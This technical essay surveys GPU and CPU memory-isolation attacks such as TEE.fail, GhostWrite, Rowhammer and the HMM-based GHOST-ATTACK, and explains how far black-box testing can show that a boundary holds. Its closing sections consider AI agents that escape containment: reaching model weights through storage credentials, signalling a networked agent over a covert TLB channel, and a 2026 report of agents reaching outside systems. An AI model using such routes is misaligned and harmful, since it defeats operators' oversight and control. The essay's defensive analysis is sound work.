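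The researchers presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, then ran the work without any protection. The customer's check passed because the report came from a real GPU in confidential mode. The researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU or read its protected memory. Normally the customer relies on the virtual machine to verify the GPU it is using, and on the processor's report to show that the virtual machine can be trusted. Once the processor's report is false, a valid GPU signature no longer establishes where the data is going or ties a laboratory's test results to the machine the customer has rented.

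Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. One was a front end for a language model. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a newer defence that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from someone who reads the memory connection directly. SecurityWeek notes that two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, whereas this one works on DDR5, which the latest servers use.

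Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. This is no obstacle to the host's owner, who already controls the kernel.

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its guarantees. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the encryption on existing processors.

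The vendors documented this exclusion before the attack, so they have not broken an explicit promise. But a customer who hears that confidential computing protects data from the cloud provider could easily miss the exclusion. The technology protects against an administrator who tries to read memory through software, but not against one who can open the server and attach equipment to a memory socket.

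Since the disclosure, some services have begun checking that their hardware is in a known data centre, or accepting only specific processors they believe are in secure locations. This makes the attack harder for an outsider running a server at home. Customers of a commercial cloud still have to trust the provider to control who can physically reach the machines.

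## What the cases show about the limits of black-box verification

The table below compares the main tests of isolation on CPUs and GPUs, including the oracle, or rule for judging results, that each used.

| Test and boundary | Access needed | Cases compared | Oracle | Failure found | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues: a user program and the rest of a RISC-V machine | Ordinary user | One program on eight CPU models | The majority's result | Direct access | No update from T-Head within six months |
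| Oleksenko and colleagues: virtual machines, kernel and user programs on x86 | Custom kernel module | One program with two secrets | Equal permitted leakage should give equal measurements | Side channels | AMD mitigated two leaks and will not fix two |
| Zhang and colleagues: MIG instances on Ampere | Modified driver, then a tenant's access | TLBs with MIG on and off | Which of two marked pages a read reaches | Side and covert channels | NVIDIA opened a ticket |
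| Jin and colleagues: virtual machines sharing an A10 | Laboratory mapping, then a tenant's access | Reads before and after the victim's turn | Which translations have gone | Side channel | Not a bug |
| Gu and colleagues (MIG cache): MIG instances on an H100 | Profiler, then a tenant's access | Cache requests with the neighbour idle and busy | The counts should match | Side channel | NVIDIA lifted its embargo after about four months |
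| Nazaraliyev and colleagues: MIG instances on a GH200 | Modified driver, then a tenant's access | A neighbour that reads few or many pages | Whether the observer's page moves | Side and covert channels | Not a security issue |
| Sorensen and Khlaaf: processes on seven vendors' GPUs | Ordinary user | What one program wrote and another read | A planted number | Direct access | Fixes for some devices |
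| Lin and colleagues (GPUThor): a user program, the GPU's memory and the host | Ordinary user | Memory before and after hammering | A known value | Direct access through altered page tables | Use ECC and the IOMMU |
| Gu and colleagues (confidential computing): the host and a protected GPU | Control of the host and the virtual machine | Registers with the mode on and off, and messages in transit | Anything readable that the mode should hide | Exposed headers, timing and queue positions | No published reply |

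None of the direct access failures came from an MMU that misapplied a correct page table. GhostWrite bypassed the tables, LeftoverLocals read a kind of memory that page tables do not protect, and the Rowhammer attacks changed the tables first. This is mildly reassuring about address translation itself, but there is little direct testing behind it, because none of these studies sent a GPU's MMU millions of awkward requests, as RISCover did with eight CPU models.

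The testers who needed only an ordinary user's access were mostly looking for a wrong value, which they could recognize without knowing how the chip works. Those who looked for side channels usually had to map hidden structures first. Wang and Oswald conclude that reverse engineering remains key to attacks on GPUs and that vendors' lack of transparency hinders systematic evaluation. Secrecy also slows attackers, but they need only one weakness, while an evaluator has to examine every component that tenants share.

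Vendors seldom disputed the measurements. They disagreed with the testers about what counts as a failure, and they were more willing to act when a test recovered the contents of memory. AMD mitigated only the two leaks that exposed memory contents. The leaks on NVIDIA's A10 and GH200 revealed only a neighbour's activity, and NVIDIA did not count them as security faults.

### From "no test failed" to "the boundary holds"

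Every test in the table found something, which is partly why the researchers published it. Tests that find nothing are less likely to reach a conference, so the table probably exaggerates how often a test succeeds. A customer usually has the opposite kind of evidence: someone has tested the boundary and reports no failures. To conclude from this that the boundary holds, the customer has to accept four premises:

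1. The tests resembled what future programs will do, including hostile ones.
2. The tester would have seen a failure if one had occurred.
3. The tester's reference for correct behaviour was right.
4. The tested chip behaves like the deployed one.

### Tests and attackers

An attacker has good reason to try what the tests left out. Oleksenko and colleagues list several things their tool doesn't cover, such as programs that rewrite their own code. The tool also keeps certain control tables at fixed addresses, so it would miss a leak that depended on the processor predicting where those tables are. Separate graphics cards seemed immune to Rowhammer until, according to The Hacker News, GPUHammer got around the obstacles by using many threads in parallel.

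Testers can also leave out a component because they trust the vendor's account of it. Zhang and colleagues left out MIG's divided cache for this reason, and Gu and colleagues later found a side channel there.

A defender of testing can reply that tests only need to be good at provoking faults, even if they don't resemble future programs, and that testers can measure how good they are. Thomas and colleagues tried RISCover on 23 bugs that an ordinary user could trigger, all of which Cascade, the fuzzer for design files, had found in open processor designs. RISCover generated programs that triggered 22 of them, and the researchers estimate that on real chips it would find all 22 in under ten seconds. The bug it missed was a leak through speculation, which RISCover does not look for.

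This is decent evidence that RISCover finds the kind of fault fuzzers find. But Cascade is a fuzzer too, so its 23 bugs are a favourable sample that leaves out any fault random testing tends to miss.

### Failures that leave no trace

RISCover compares registers and the memory pages a program has used. GhostWrite usually changes a byte somewhere else, so the comparison would not have shown it. RISCover detected the fault only because the C910 failed to raise an exception that the C906 raised. If the C910 had raised the exception and written the byte anyway, the results would have matched, and RISCover would probably have missed the fault unless the stray byte crashed the machine.

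Even a direct check can miss GhostWrite's write. In some of the trials by Thomas and colleagues, the cache held a modified copy of the target data that the processor had not yet written back to memory. Writing that copy back erased GhostWrite's change, so the test read the old value.

Controlled laboratory conditions can also hide failures. For example, a tester who let a GH200 go idle between runs would lose the access counts left by an earlier program. Oleksenko and colleagues warn that their measuring code disturbs the processor and could, in the worst case, hide a leak.

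The best remedy is to include a known failure in the test, as Oleksenko and colleagues did by testing processors with known leaks. On a GPU, a tester with a modified driver could deliberately map one physical page into two contexts and check that the test reports the shared data. If it does, a clean result without the deliberate fault is much stronger evidence of isolation. But the check covers only failures similar to the planted one.

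### When the reference is wrong

RISCover relies on a majority vote among eight models, but four came from T-Head, three from SiFive and one from SpacemiT, and models from one company may well share parts of their design. Thomas and colleagues found a case that a vote would not have settled. On half of the models, three from T-Head and the one from SpacemiT, a load from certain invalid addresses hangs until the next interrupt.

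Even an incorrect reference can be useful, because any disagreement gives the tester a reason to look more closely. The tester can then use the RISC-V specification to determine which chip is wrong. Comparing chips completely misses a fault only if every chip shares it in the same form.

Testers of GPUs have no such specification, so they have to choose a standard. A tester who adopted the narrow standard that NVIDIA applied to the A10 could observe a leak through the TLB and still report that no test had failed. A customer who receives a clean report should therefore ask what the tester would have counted as a failure.

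### The chip in the laboratory and the chip in the cloud

Faults in a chip's logic tend to appear in every copy of the chip. Thomas and colleagues used GhostWrite to read memory on three boards with 4, 8 and 16 GB of memory, and the attack worked in all 20 attempts, with a reboot between attempts. Physical faults vary much more from one copy to another. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the number of Rowhammer bit flips differed more than tenfold among graphics cards of the same model.

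A clean result on one card is therefore weak evidence about another, and a provider may also use different firmware or settings. Published source code isn't a reliable record of what is in the chip either, because T-Head's open version of the C910 lacks the unit that contains the GhostWrite bug.

Testers can reduce these doubts by repeating the last stage of a test on the machine that customers rent, as Zhang and colleagues did with MIG. Attestation can confirm that the firmware version is the same, but it can't reveal a difference in the circuits. Neither method helps if the provider later changes a setting.

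### How much a clean run proves

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests, all chosen in the same way, and each has probability p of failing. The probability that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%. If the true failure rate were any higher, the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. To find the bound, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

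n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean tests, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

RISCover's fastest chip ran 59,205 instructions a second. At three instructions per test, that is 19,735 tests a second, or about 1.7 billion a day. A day without failures would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 ÷ 1.7 billion, or about 1.8 failures per billion tests.

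That figure applies only to tests that the fuzzer generates in the same way. GhostWrite affects 8 of the 1,283 instructions that RISCover could choose from. If the fuzzer chose evenly, about 0.6% of its instructions would be faulty, so it would find the problem almost at once. However, the faulty instructions have invalid encodings, so ordinary programs should never contain them. A tester who ran ordinary software on a C910 for a year would see no failures and could calculate an extremely low bound on the failure rate. That bound would be correct for ordinary software but would not apply to an attacker, who could run the faulty instructions deliberately.

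Testers can also easily count too many tests. Oleksenko and colleagues set each of their campaigns to run 100,000 random programs with 50 inputs each, or 5 million combinations. But if a program contains nothing that could trigger a leak, none of its 50 inputs will reveal one. The cautious choice is therefore n = 100,000, which gives a bound of 3 in 100,000 programs if the campaign finds no leaks. Using all 5 million combinations would make the bound 50 times lower without good reason.

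The same problem arises with Rowhammer. Hu and colleagues found no bit flips on eight RTX 6000 cards from the Ada generation. They hammered many rows, but rows on one card share the same defences, so the sample size for a claim about Ada cards in general is eight. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so small a sample, but the exact 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. Even if the eight cards were a random sample, nearly a third of all such cards could be vulnerable to the method that failed on these eight. The calculation does not cover better methods.

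### Triggers that random tests miss

If a chip skipped its permission check only when a certain register held one particular 64-bit number, a tester would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values to try. At 19,735 tests a second, with a new random number in each, hitting the right one would take about 30 million years on average. Running the tests on a thousand chips at once would still take about 30,000 years.

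The bound of 1.8 in a billion would be true of this chip, because its failure rate in random tests is far lower. But anyone who knew the number that triggers the failure could break the isolation on the first attempt. The average failure rate therefore doesn't measure how well the isolation holds against an attacker who can choose the input.

Some input spaces are small enough to test completely. A four-byte RISC-V instruction has at most 30 variable bits, or about a billion possible encodings, and the fastest chip tested with RISCover could run each of them once within a day. Thomas and colleagues found that SiFive's P550 processor executes 41,943,072 undocumented encodings. They suspect a fault in the instruction decoder, because these encodings act like ordinary instructions such as shifts. However, no tester could try every encoding with every possible combination of register values.

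In 2023, the security company Kaspersky reported an attack on iPhones that used hardware registers Apple had not documented and its firmware did not appear to use. Through these registers, the attackers could write to memory that the phone's hardware was supposed to protect even from a compromised kernel. A write took effect only if the attackers also supplied a check value calculated from the data.

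Kaspersky's researchers guessed that the registers were meant for debugging or factory testing, or that Apple had included them by mistake. They did not know how the attackers had learned to use them. Apple blocked the method in a software update, and the flaw is listed publicly as CVE-2023-38606.

Random testing would have had little chance of finding this. A tester would have needed both the right registers and the right check value, and a wrong guess would have looked much like writing to a register that does nothing. An ordinary app could not have reached the registers anyway without first exploiting other flaws, as the attackers did. Gu and colleagues' scan of an H100's control registers has a similar limitation because it only read them.

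Accidental faults are usually easier to trigger. RISCover found each of its four exploitable vulnerabilities in less than 50 minutes. These times somewhat understate how hard accidental faults are to find, because they exclude any that testing missed. Still, they suggest that a few days of random testing is a worthwhile check for careless mistakes. Such testing does not protect against a deliberately planted trigger or a password-protected debugging feature.

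### Testing and proving the design

A reviewer with the design files could read the circuit that checks for the 64-bit number instead of trying to guess the number. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such files can reveal, using one module of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. The module receives configuration requests and forwards them to 17 other units, some of which move data to and from memory. Someone who gained control of those units might be able to redirect a model's weights or outputs.

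Each request has 50 bits: 16 for an address, 32 for data and 2 for flags that describe the type of request. No bits identify the sender or its privileges, so the module cannot tell from the request whether the sender is trusted. A reader can see this in the files without running any tests.

The researchers then used language models to write a threat analysis, a test plan and test programs, and ran the tests in simulation. They sent the module 31 requests without any proof of privilege, and it accepted all of them. It forwarded 30 to the units they were addressed to. The other request had an address that belongs to no unit.

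Hasan and colleagues studied only this module and do not claim that any product is vulnerable. A company that builds NVDLA into a larger chip may block untrusted requests before they reach the module. A black-box tester could check whether an untrusted program's request gets all the way through a finished product, but if the request failed, they would not know what had stopped it or whether another route was open.

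The study used simulation, which tries one case at a time, as tests on a chip do. In a formal proof, software shows mathematically that a stated property holds for every possible input to a model of the design, so a proof could rule out the 64-bit trigger.

The result depends on choosing the right property. Hasan and colleagues note that properties written by language models are useful only if they meaningfully constrain the design. In the NVDLA module, for instance, the signal that accepts requests is permanently on, so the module never refuses a request. For that reason alone, an engineer could easily prove that it never forwards a request it has refused.

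A proof also covers only the behavior that its model includes. Suppose engineers at NVIDIA proved that no MIG instance can receive another's data. If their model included the values that programs read but not how long the reads took, the proof could be sound while the covert channel through the shared TLB remained open. A whole GPU is generally too large to prove in one piece, so engineers tend to prove modules separately and make assumptions about the rest. A safety proof for the NVDLA module might assume that another component filters its requests, and someone would still have to check that the component exists.

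Neither simulation nor proof examines the manufactured chip. Thomas and colleagues note that synthesis, in which software turns the design files into circuits, can introduce bugs that are invisible in the files. Manufacturing can then add defects to individual chips. Logical models also normally assume that memory keeps the values written to it, an assumption that Rowhammer violates.

Design files and finished chips are most useful together. RISCover found the instruction sequence that halts the C906 by testing the silicon. Thomas and colleagues then reproduced the halt with a six-instruction program in a simulation of T-Head's published design, which showed that the fault was in the published files. The simulated processor stopped after 11.5 microseconds of simulated time, which took two and a half minutes to run. Cascade had missed the fault in the same design because it does not generate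 the T-Head instructions involved.

### Accelerators that few outsiders have tested

Six of the nine tests in the table examine only NVIDIA GPUs, and even for those the coverage is uneven. Wang and Oswald describe the connections between GPUs as an emerging and under-protected target, especially in AI data centres. They wrote in 2024 that the security of large language models running across several GPUs was largely unexplored.

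The evidence on AMD's Instinct data-centre GPUs comes mainly from AMD. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not test any of them. CERT/CC records that the researchers believed the leak might also affect machine learning in data centres, and this concern appears justified because AMD later released fixes for the MI210 and MI300X. AMD's statement that the separate leak through main memory does not affect Instinct GPUs is based on its own assessment, not an outside test.

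The available evidence on Huawei is a design proposal, *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2022), from Huawei's research centre in Zurich and ETH Zürich. It adds hardware protection to an AI accelerator, which slowed real AI workloads by 0.42% to 8% in simulation. The proposal does not cover side channels, although most of the findings on NVIDIA's GPUs involve them. In the design, tenants may share an accelerator only if it has this type of hardware protection, and an older one without it serves a single tenant at a time. That is a sensible precaution, but the study did not test how well the Ascend chips that Huawei sells keep tenants apart.

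None of the tests in the table used Google's TPUs or AWS's Trainium chips, so the table provides no evidence of how well these chips isolate tenants. Both companies offer the chips mainly through their own clouds, where a researcher can run programs but does not control the hypervisor or the physical machine. The researcher could still time memory accesses, but the grey-box stage that came before most of the attacks on NVIDIA's GPUs would be much harder.

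If a provider rents each whole chip to one customer at a time, the main concern is that one customer's data will stay in memory for the next to read. A marker test could check this in principle. The tester would fill the chip's memory with a known number, end the rental, start a new one and look for the number. The vendor's programming tools would have to let the tester read memory that the tester's own program had not yet written. The tester would also have to get the same chip back and be able to recognize it, because otherwise a memory full of zeros might only mean that the number was on a different chip.

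## What memory isolation keeps a deployed AI system from reaching

A language model cannot read or write memory by itself. Its weights are numbers, which a serving program loads onto a GPU and combines with numbers that represent the user's text to produce a reply. All the memory accesses come from the serving program, through its code on the host processor and the routines it launches on the GPU. The MMU treats these accesses like any other program's, whatever the model writes in its reply.

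When an operator lets the model act, people usually call the system an agent. Suppose a company runs a coding assistant. A user reports a bug, and the model replies with a short Python program. Other software runs that program in a container and adds its output to the model's next prompt. The program is a second source of memory accesses, and it can attempt anything that a program written by a person could.

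The serving program needs the weights and a GPU, but the agent's code may need neither. What that code can reach depends mostly on where the company runs it.

### One assistant in four arrangements

The table compares four places where the company could run the agent's code.

| Where the agent's code runs | What the MMU and IOMMU block | What they permit | Software that must be sound |
|---|---|---|---|
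| On the host processor, without a GPU | Other programs' memory | The code's own host memory | The operating system's kernel or the hypervisor, and the container software |
| In a MIG slice | Memory in other slices, and host memory that the driver has not opened to the GPU | The code's own memory in the slice, and host buffers that the driver has opened | The same software, plus the GPU's driver and firmware |
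| In a virtual machine with a whole GPU | Host memory outside the virtual machine | Potentially all the virtual machine's memory and all the GPU's | The hypervisor and the GPU's firmware |
| In a process whose memory the CPU and GPU share | Other processes' memory | For GPU code, everything the host program itself can use | The kernel, the driver, and every GPU routine in the process |

Code without access to the GPU driver cannot create a GPU context, so it has no page table through which to reach GPU memory. It also doesn't control a device, so the IOMMU has nothing to check. If the serving program runs on the same machine, the CPU's MMU separates that program's host memory from the code's. This separation can fail too, as GhostWrite showed, but the agent would have to find a fault in the CPU or the kernel. The agent does have one indirect route to the GPU, because its output goes into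 the next prompt, which the serving program sends to the GPU as data.

In a MIG slice, the agent's code has its own GPU context, whose page table should contain no pages from the serving program's slice. Slices still leak some information about their activity through shared components such as the last-level TLB and, on Grace Hopper, the page-migration counters, but nobody read another slice's data in the tests that found these leaks.

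If the company assigns the slices to containers, the containers all depend on one driver on the host, and GPUBreach showed that the IOMMU can't fully protect a weak driver. Lin and colleagues inspected NVIDIA's driver by hand and found dozens of places where it used data from the GPU without checking it. One of these flaws let GPUBreach write four bytes to a kernel memory address of the attacker's choice, though no one has used the attack to cross a MIG boundary.

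When a virtual machine has a whole GPU, NVIDIA's driver runs inside that virtual machine. An agent that gained administrator rights there could modify the driver and rewrite the GPU's page table, as testers do in their laboratories, and the GPU's MMU would then enforce the agent's version. The IOMMU would still block the GPU from host memory outside the virtual machine, because the hypervisor controls the IOMMU's tables. Driver bugs like those that GPUBreach exploited should also do less harm, because the driver that reads the GPU's messages runs in the virtual machine, not on the host. However, if the company runs the serving program in the same virtual machine as the agent, this boundary does not protect the model's weights, and an agent with administrator rights can reach them.

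With managed memory, a program chooses which data both the CPU and GPU can address. Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), a Linux feature that NVIDIA's driver supports, lets GPU code use any memory that the host program has allocated in the ordinary way. As with managed memory, the driver moves a page to the GPU when GPU code accesses it. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, the benefits include using the same pointer on both processors and working with more data than the GPU's memory holds.

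The drawback of Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM) is that GPU code gets the same access to host memory as the program that launched it. Roh, Choi and colleagues report in *GHost in the Shell* that NVIDIA's open-source driver has turned HMM on by default since version r535, given CUDA 12.2 and a recent enough Linux kernel. Few large applications use HMM yet, but it also affects programs whose developers never intended to use it.

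In all four arrangements, the machine's owner can normally read everything, unless the company also uses confidential computing.

### Many users in one process

A single serving program usually handles requests from several of the assistant's users together, rather than a separate program running for each user, because this makes better use of the GPU. The program stores each user's prompt and a cache of intermediate results, which saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for every new word. All of this data sits in one GPU context with one page table. The MMU checks whether that context may use a page, but it cannot check which user the access is for.

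Suppose the program stores the caches in one large array, with 1,000,000 bytes for each user. User 3's cache starts at position 3,000,000 and user 4's at 4,000,000. A GPU routine processing user 3's request should read byte 50 of user 3's cache but miscalculates the offset as 1,000,050. It therefore reads position 4,000,050, which is byte 50 of user 4's cache. The page table permits the access, so the MMU raises no fault, and user 4's data may influence the reply to user 3.

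The same can happen when the caches are separate allocations. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* notes that an out-of-bounds access can pass from one valid allocation to another without touching any unmapped memory in between. According to *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026), CUDA does not check the bounds of an allocation or whether the program has already freed it, because the checks would slow programs down. If user 3 leaves and the program gives the freed space to user 5, a routine that still holds the old address can read user 5's cache.

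The company could run a separate process for each user so that the MMU keeps their data apart. But a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB, so ten processes would need 140 GB for the weights alone, unless they could share a read-only copy. The company would also lose the efficiency of handling requests together. Most operators will find that too expensive and will instead rely on the serving program being correct.

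*CuFuzz* describes out-of-bounds writes in GPU routines, including one for matrix multiplication, that could corrupt neighbouring data. The paper suggests that an attacker might trigger such a bug by sending a crafted input to a service that uses the GPU, but it does not demonstrate this on a running service.

An attacker who can write out of bounds in GPU memory may be able to run their own code on the GPU as well as corrupt data. CPU operating systems normally prevent a program from running instructions from memory it can also write to. GPUs lack this protection, according to earlier studies cited in *GPU-Fuzz* (2026), so an out-of-bounds write can change the instructions of a GPU routine.

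Li, Devietti and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Design Considerations for Finding CUDA Bugs Through GPU-Native Fuzzing*, found that the number of publicly listed vulnerabilities from NVIDIA and AMD rose quickly between 2021 and 2025. Part of the rise may be because more people are looking. To measure how much of NVIDIA's closed-source linear algebra library an outsider can easily exercise, they also ran 11 of the sample programs that NVIDIA publishes for it. On average, a sample reached 26% of the blocks of GPU code, with a range from 9% to 64%. NVIDIA wrote the samples as demonstrations, so the result is little evidence of how the company does its own testing, but an outsider who relied on them would leave about three quarters of that code untested.

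### From a GPU routine to the host program

Without HMM, a memory error in a GPU routine can damage GPU memory and any host buffers the program has opened to the GPU. With HMM, it can also damage the rest of the host program's memory. In their GHOST-ATTACK study, Roh and colleagues tested how much an attacker could gain from this, using a desktop computer with an RTX 4060, NVIDIA's driver version 570 and CUDA 12.8.

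The researchers first got hostile code onto the GPU in two ways. They added a flawed GPU routine to PyTorch, modelled on a known PyTorch vulnerability, and sent it an input with hidden instructions that the GPU then ran. They also added a hostile routine directly to the Chrome browser, because web pages cannot yet run CUDA code.

The hostile code then had to find the right place to write in the host program's memory. Operating systems place the parts of a program at random addresses so that attackers don't know where to write. NVIDIA's CUDA library weakened this defence by placing one region at the same address every time. From there, the GPU code could find a record of where everything else was. It then overwrote a value that determines which code the host program runs next.

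In PyTorch, the researchers could run any command on the machine with the program's rights. In Chrome, they could send requests of their choice to device drivers from inside the browser's restricted GPU process. An attacker could combine this with a driver bug to take over the machine, although the researchers did not do so. They reported their findings to NVIDIA in June 2025.

The MMUs and IOMMUs in these tests correctly enforced HMM's rule, which gives GPU code the same memory access as the host program. The study shows that, with HMM on, one exploitable GPU routine can be enough for an attacker to take control of the whole host program. In the coding assistant's case, the attacker could then read every prompt and password in the serving program's memory, even data that never goes to the GPU. An attacker who kept control could also read what later users typed. The researchers planted the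 flaws themselves, so the study does not show that current versions of PyTorch or Chrome are vulnerable to this attack.

### Adding checks in software and hardware

The simplest remedy is to switch HMM off and use managed memory. Roh and colleagues consider this secure, but programmers then have to mark the data that both processors need.

They also built a defence, SHELL, that keeps HMM's convenience. A host program has to pass the GPU the address of any data a routine is meant to use. SHELL's compiler finds where this happens and adds code that gives the driver a list of the memory involved. When GPU code touches a host page that is not yet on the GPU, the driver moves the page only if it is on the list.

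The driver moves memory in 64 KB blocks. Suppose a password lies 40,000 bytes into a block, and an array meant for the GPU starts 50,000 bytes into the same block. If the driver moves the array, the password goes with it. SHELL therefore puts data for the GPU in separate blocks.

SHELL stopped both versions of the attack from reaching the host program's private memory. It does not stop a flawed routine from running the attacker's code on the GPU, so other users' caches there would still be exposed. It would probably also need changes to work on Grace Hopper, because it runs its check when the driver handles a page fault, and a Grace Hopper GPU can get translations from the operating system's page table without involving the driver.

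*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) concerns a different boundary, the one between applications that run in one GPU context. The system gives each application a contiguous partition of the GPU's address space. It adds two instructions before every read and write in the GPU routines to keep the address inside the partition, and a trusted process then launches all the routines.

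Suppose an application's partition covers addresses 32 to 47. Guardian's two instructions keep the last four binary digits of each address and replace the rest with those of 32. Address 37 is 100101 in binary, so it does not change. Address 53, which belongs to a neighbouring application, is 110101. Its last four digits are 0101, so it also becomes 37, and the application accesses its own memory instead of its neighbour's.

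This takes about 8 clock cycles, compared with 28 for a read from the fastest cache and 220 to 350 for a read from main memory. A check that detects the bad address and stops the routine takes about 80 cycles. With the faster method, however, a faulty program continues to run and may damage its own data. Each partition's size also has to be a power of two, so an application that needs 9 GB occupies 16 GB.

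*CAMI* (Lan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hardware check meant to stop one GPU thread from accessing another's private memory. This memory holds a thread's variables and the address it returns to after a function call. NVIDIA calls it local memory, but it is separate from the on-chip store that leaked in LeftoverLocals. Earlier research had found that one thread could reach another's private memory through an ordinary address. CAMI adds the owner's thread number to the page-table entry, and the MMU compares it with the number of the thread making the request. In simulation, this blocked attempts to change another thread's variable, read its secret and redirect its function's return.

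CAMI records one owner for each page, so two threads cannot keep private data on the same page. This could use a lot of memory. With 100,000 threads and 4 KB pages, the private memory would take up at least 410 MB. With 2 MB pages, it would take up about 200 GB, which is more than most GPUs have.

| Remedy | What it keeps apart | Where its designers measured it | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELL | GPU code and the host program's private memory | One climate-data application on an RTX 4060 | About 1% overall, and 12.1% for each page fault |
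| Guardian | Applications in one GPU context | The machine-learning frameworks Caffe and PyTorch on an RTX A4000 | 9% on average, with a range of 4% to 12% |
| CAMI | The private memory of GPU threads | Eight benchmark programs on a simulated GPU | 1.3% on average, and 4.7% at worst |

SHELL's overall overhead is the least certain because it was measured on a single application. A program that moved pages more often would lose more time to the slower page faults. Guardian's figures compare it with running each application alone under ordinary CUDA. When several applications shared the GPU, Guardian was 4.84% slower than MPS but cut the total running time by 37% compared with time-slicing.

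SHELL, Guardian and CAMI do not separate two users of the same serving program. SHELL lets GPU code use all of the program's GPU memory. Guardian treats the serving program as one application. Giving each user a partition would not be enough, because Guardian passes one partition to each routine, and a single routine often works for several users at once. CAMI does not check the GPU's global memory, where programs normally keep large data such as prompts and caches. Debugging tools can check the bounds of every allocation, but Pavlidakis and colleagues consider them too slow for normal use and say they need too much memory.

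### Network access, credentials and tools

Suppose the company also lets the assistant send email. The model writes a reply specifying the email tool, the recipient and the message. The software around the model recognizes the request, adds the company's password from its own memory and sends the message. Each memory access is legitimate, so the MMU allows it. The MMU can check whether a program may use a page, but not whether the program should send the page's contents to somebody outside the company.

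The weights need protection in storage as well as in GPU memory. Memory isolation may keep the agent from reading the copy in GPU memory, but the company also keeps the weights in a file. If the agent's container holds a password for the company's storage service, the agent's code may be able to download that file without accessing the GPU.

Operators have to set these limits elsewhere, for example with network rules, passwords that give access only to what a task needs, and software that approves or refuses each use of a tool. In a technical report on its test environment, OpenAI describes giving agents a container with tools such as Python and a browser, while controlling the container's network access separately. OpenAI intended some tasks to run without the internet and let others install software through an internal service. In 2026, agents used internet access to reach outside systems.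 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) trace that access to flaws in a shared software service, a misconfigured test environment and, in one case, the testers' deliberate choice.

Weak memory isolation can undermine good network rules. An agent without network access could use the covert channel through the shared TLB to signal a cooperating agent that has network access, and the network rules would not detect the signals. A memory error in the serving program can also leak one user's data in the reply to another user, without using a forbidden connection.

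### What a passed test supports

If the agent's code has no GPU access, the company learns little about that code by testing the GPU's isolation. The company should confirm that the container cannot open the GPU driver, and use CPU tests to check the boundary between programs. If the container cannot open the driver, the company can reasonably infer that the agent's code cannot issue GPU memory accesses under those settings, but not that the code's output is safe for the serving program to process.

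To test MIG, the company can fill the serving program's slice with a random number and have code in the agent's slice search all the memory it can obtain. If the test can detect a deliberately shared page, not finding the number is good evidence against simple direct reads between slices on that GPU, with that driver and firmware. This result does not rule out timing leaks, bit flips or driver bugs that the test did not trigger.

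A test of a virtual machine with its own GPU should start with administrator rights inside that virtual machine, because an agent might gain them. The physical machine's owner puts a random number in host memory outside the virtual machine, and the tester tries to read it through the GPU. If the IOMMU blocks the read, the owner can infer that the hypervisor has configured it correctly for that memory. A tenant can't run this test alone because only the owner can place the number. A separate test for leftover data is needed to check whether the provider clears the GPU before the next customer gets it.

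Where the CPU and GPU share memory, finding no leak between two processes does not show what GPU code inside one of them can reach. To test that, the company can put a random number in the serving program's ordinary host memory and have a harmless GPU routine in the same program try to read it. The read should succeed with HMM on, because HMM permits it, and cause a fault with HMM off. If the read does fault with HMM off, the company can infer that a GPU memory error would not reach ordinary host memory through HMM.

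The company can check whether users' data stays separate by putting a random number in one test user's prompt and looking for it in the replies to others. This tests the serving software, so a clean result is evidence only for the kinds of requests tested. For instance, a bug that appears only with an unusually long prompt could still expose another user's data.
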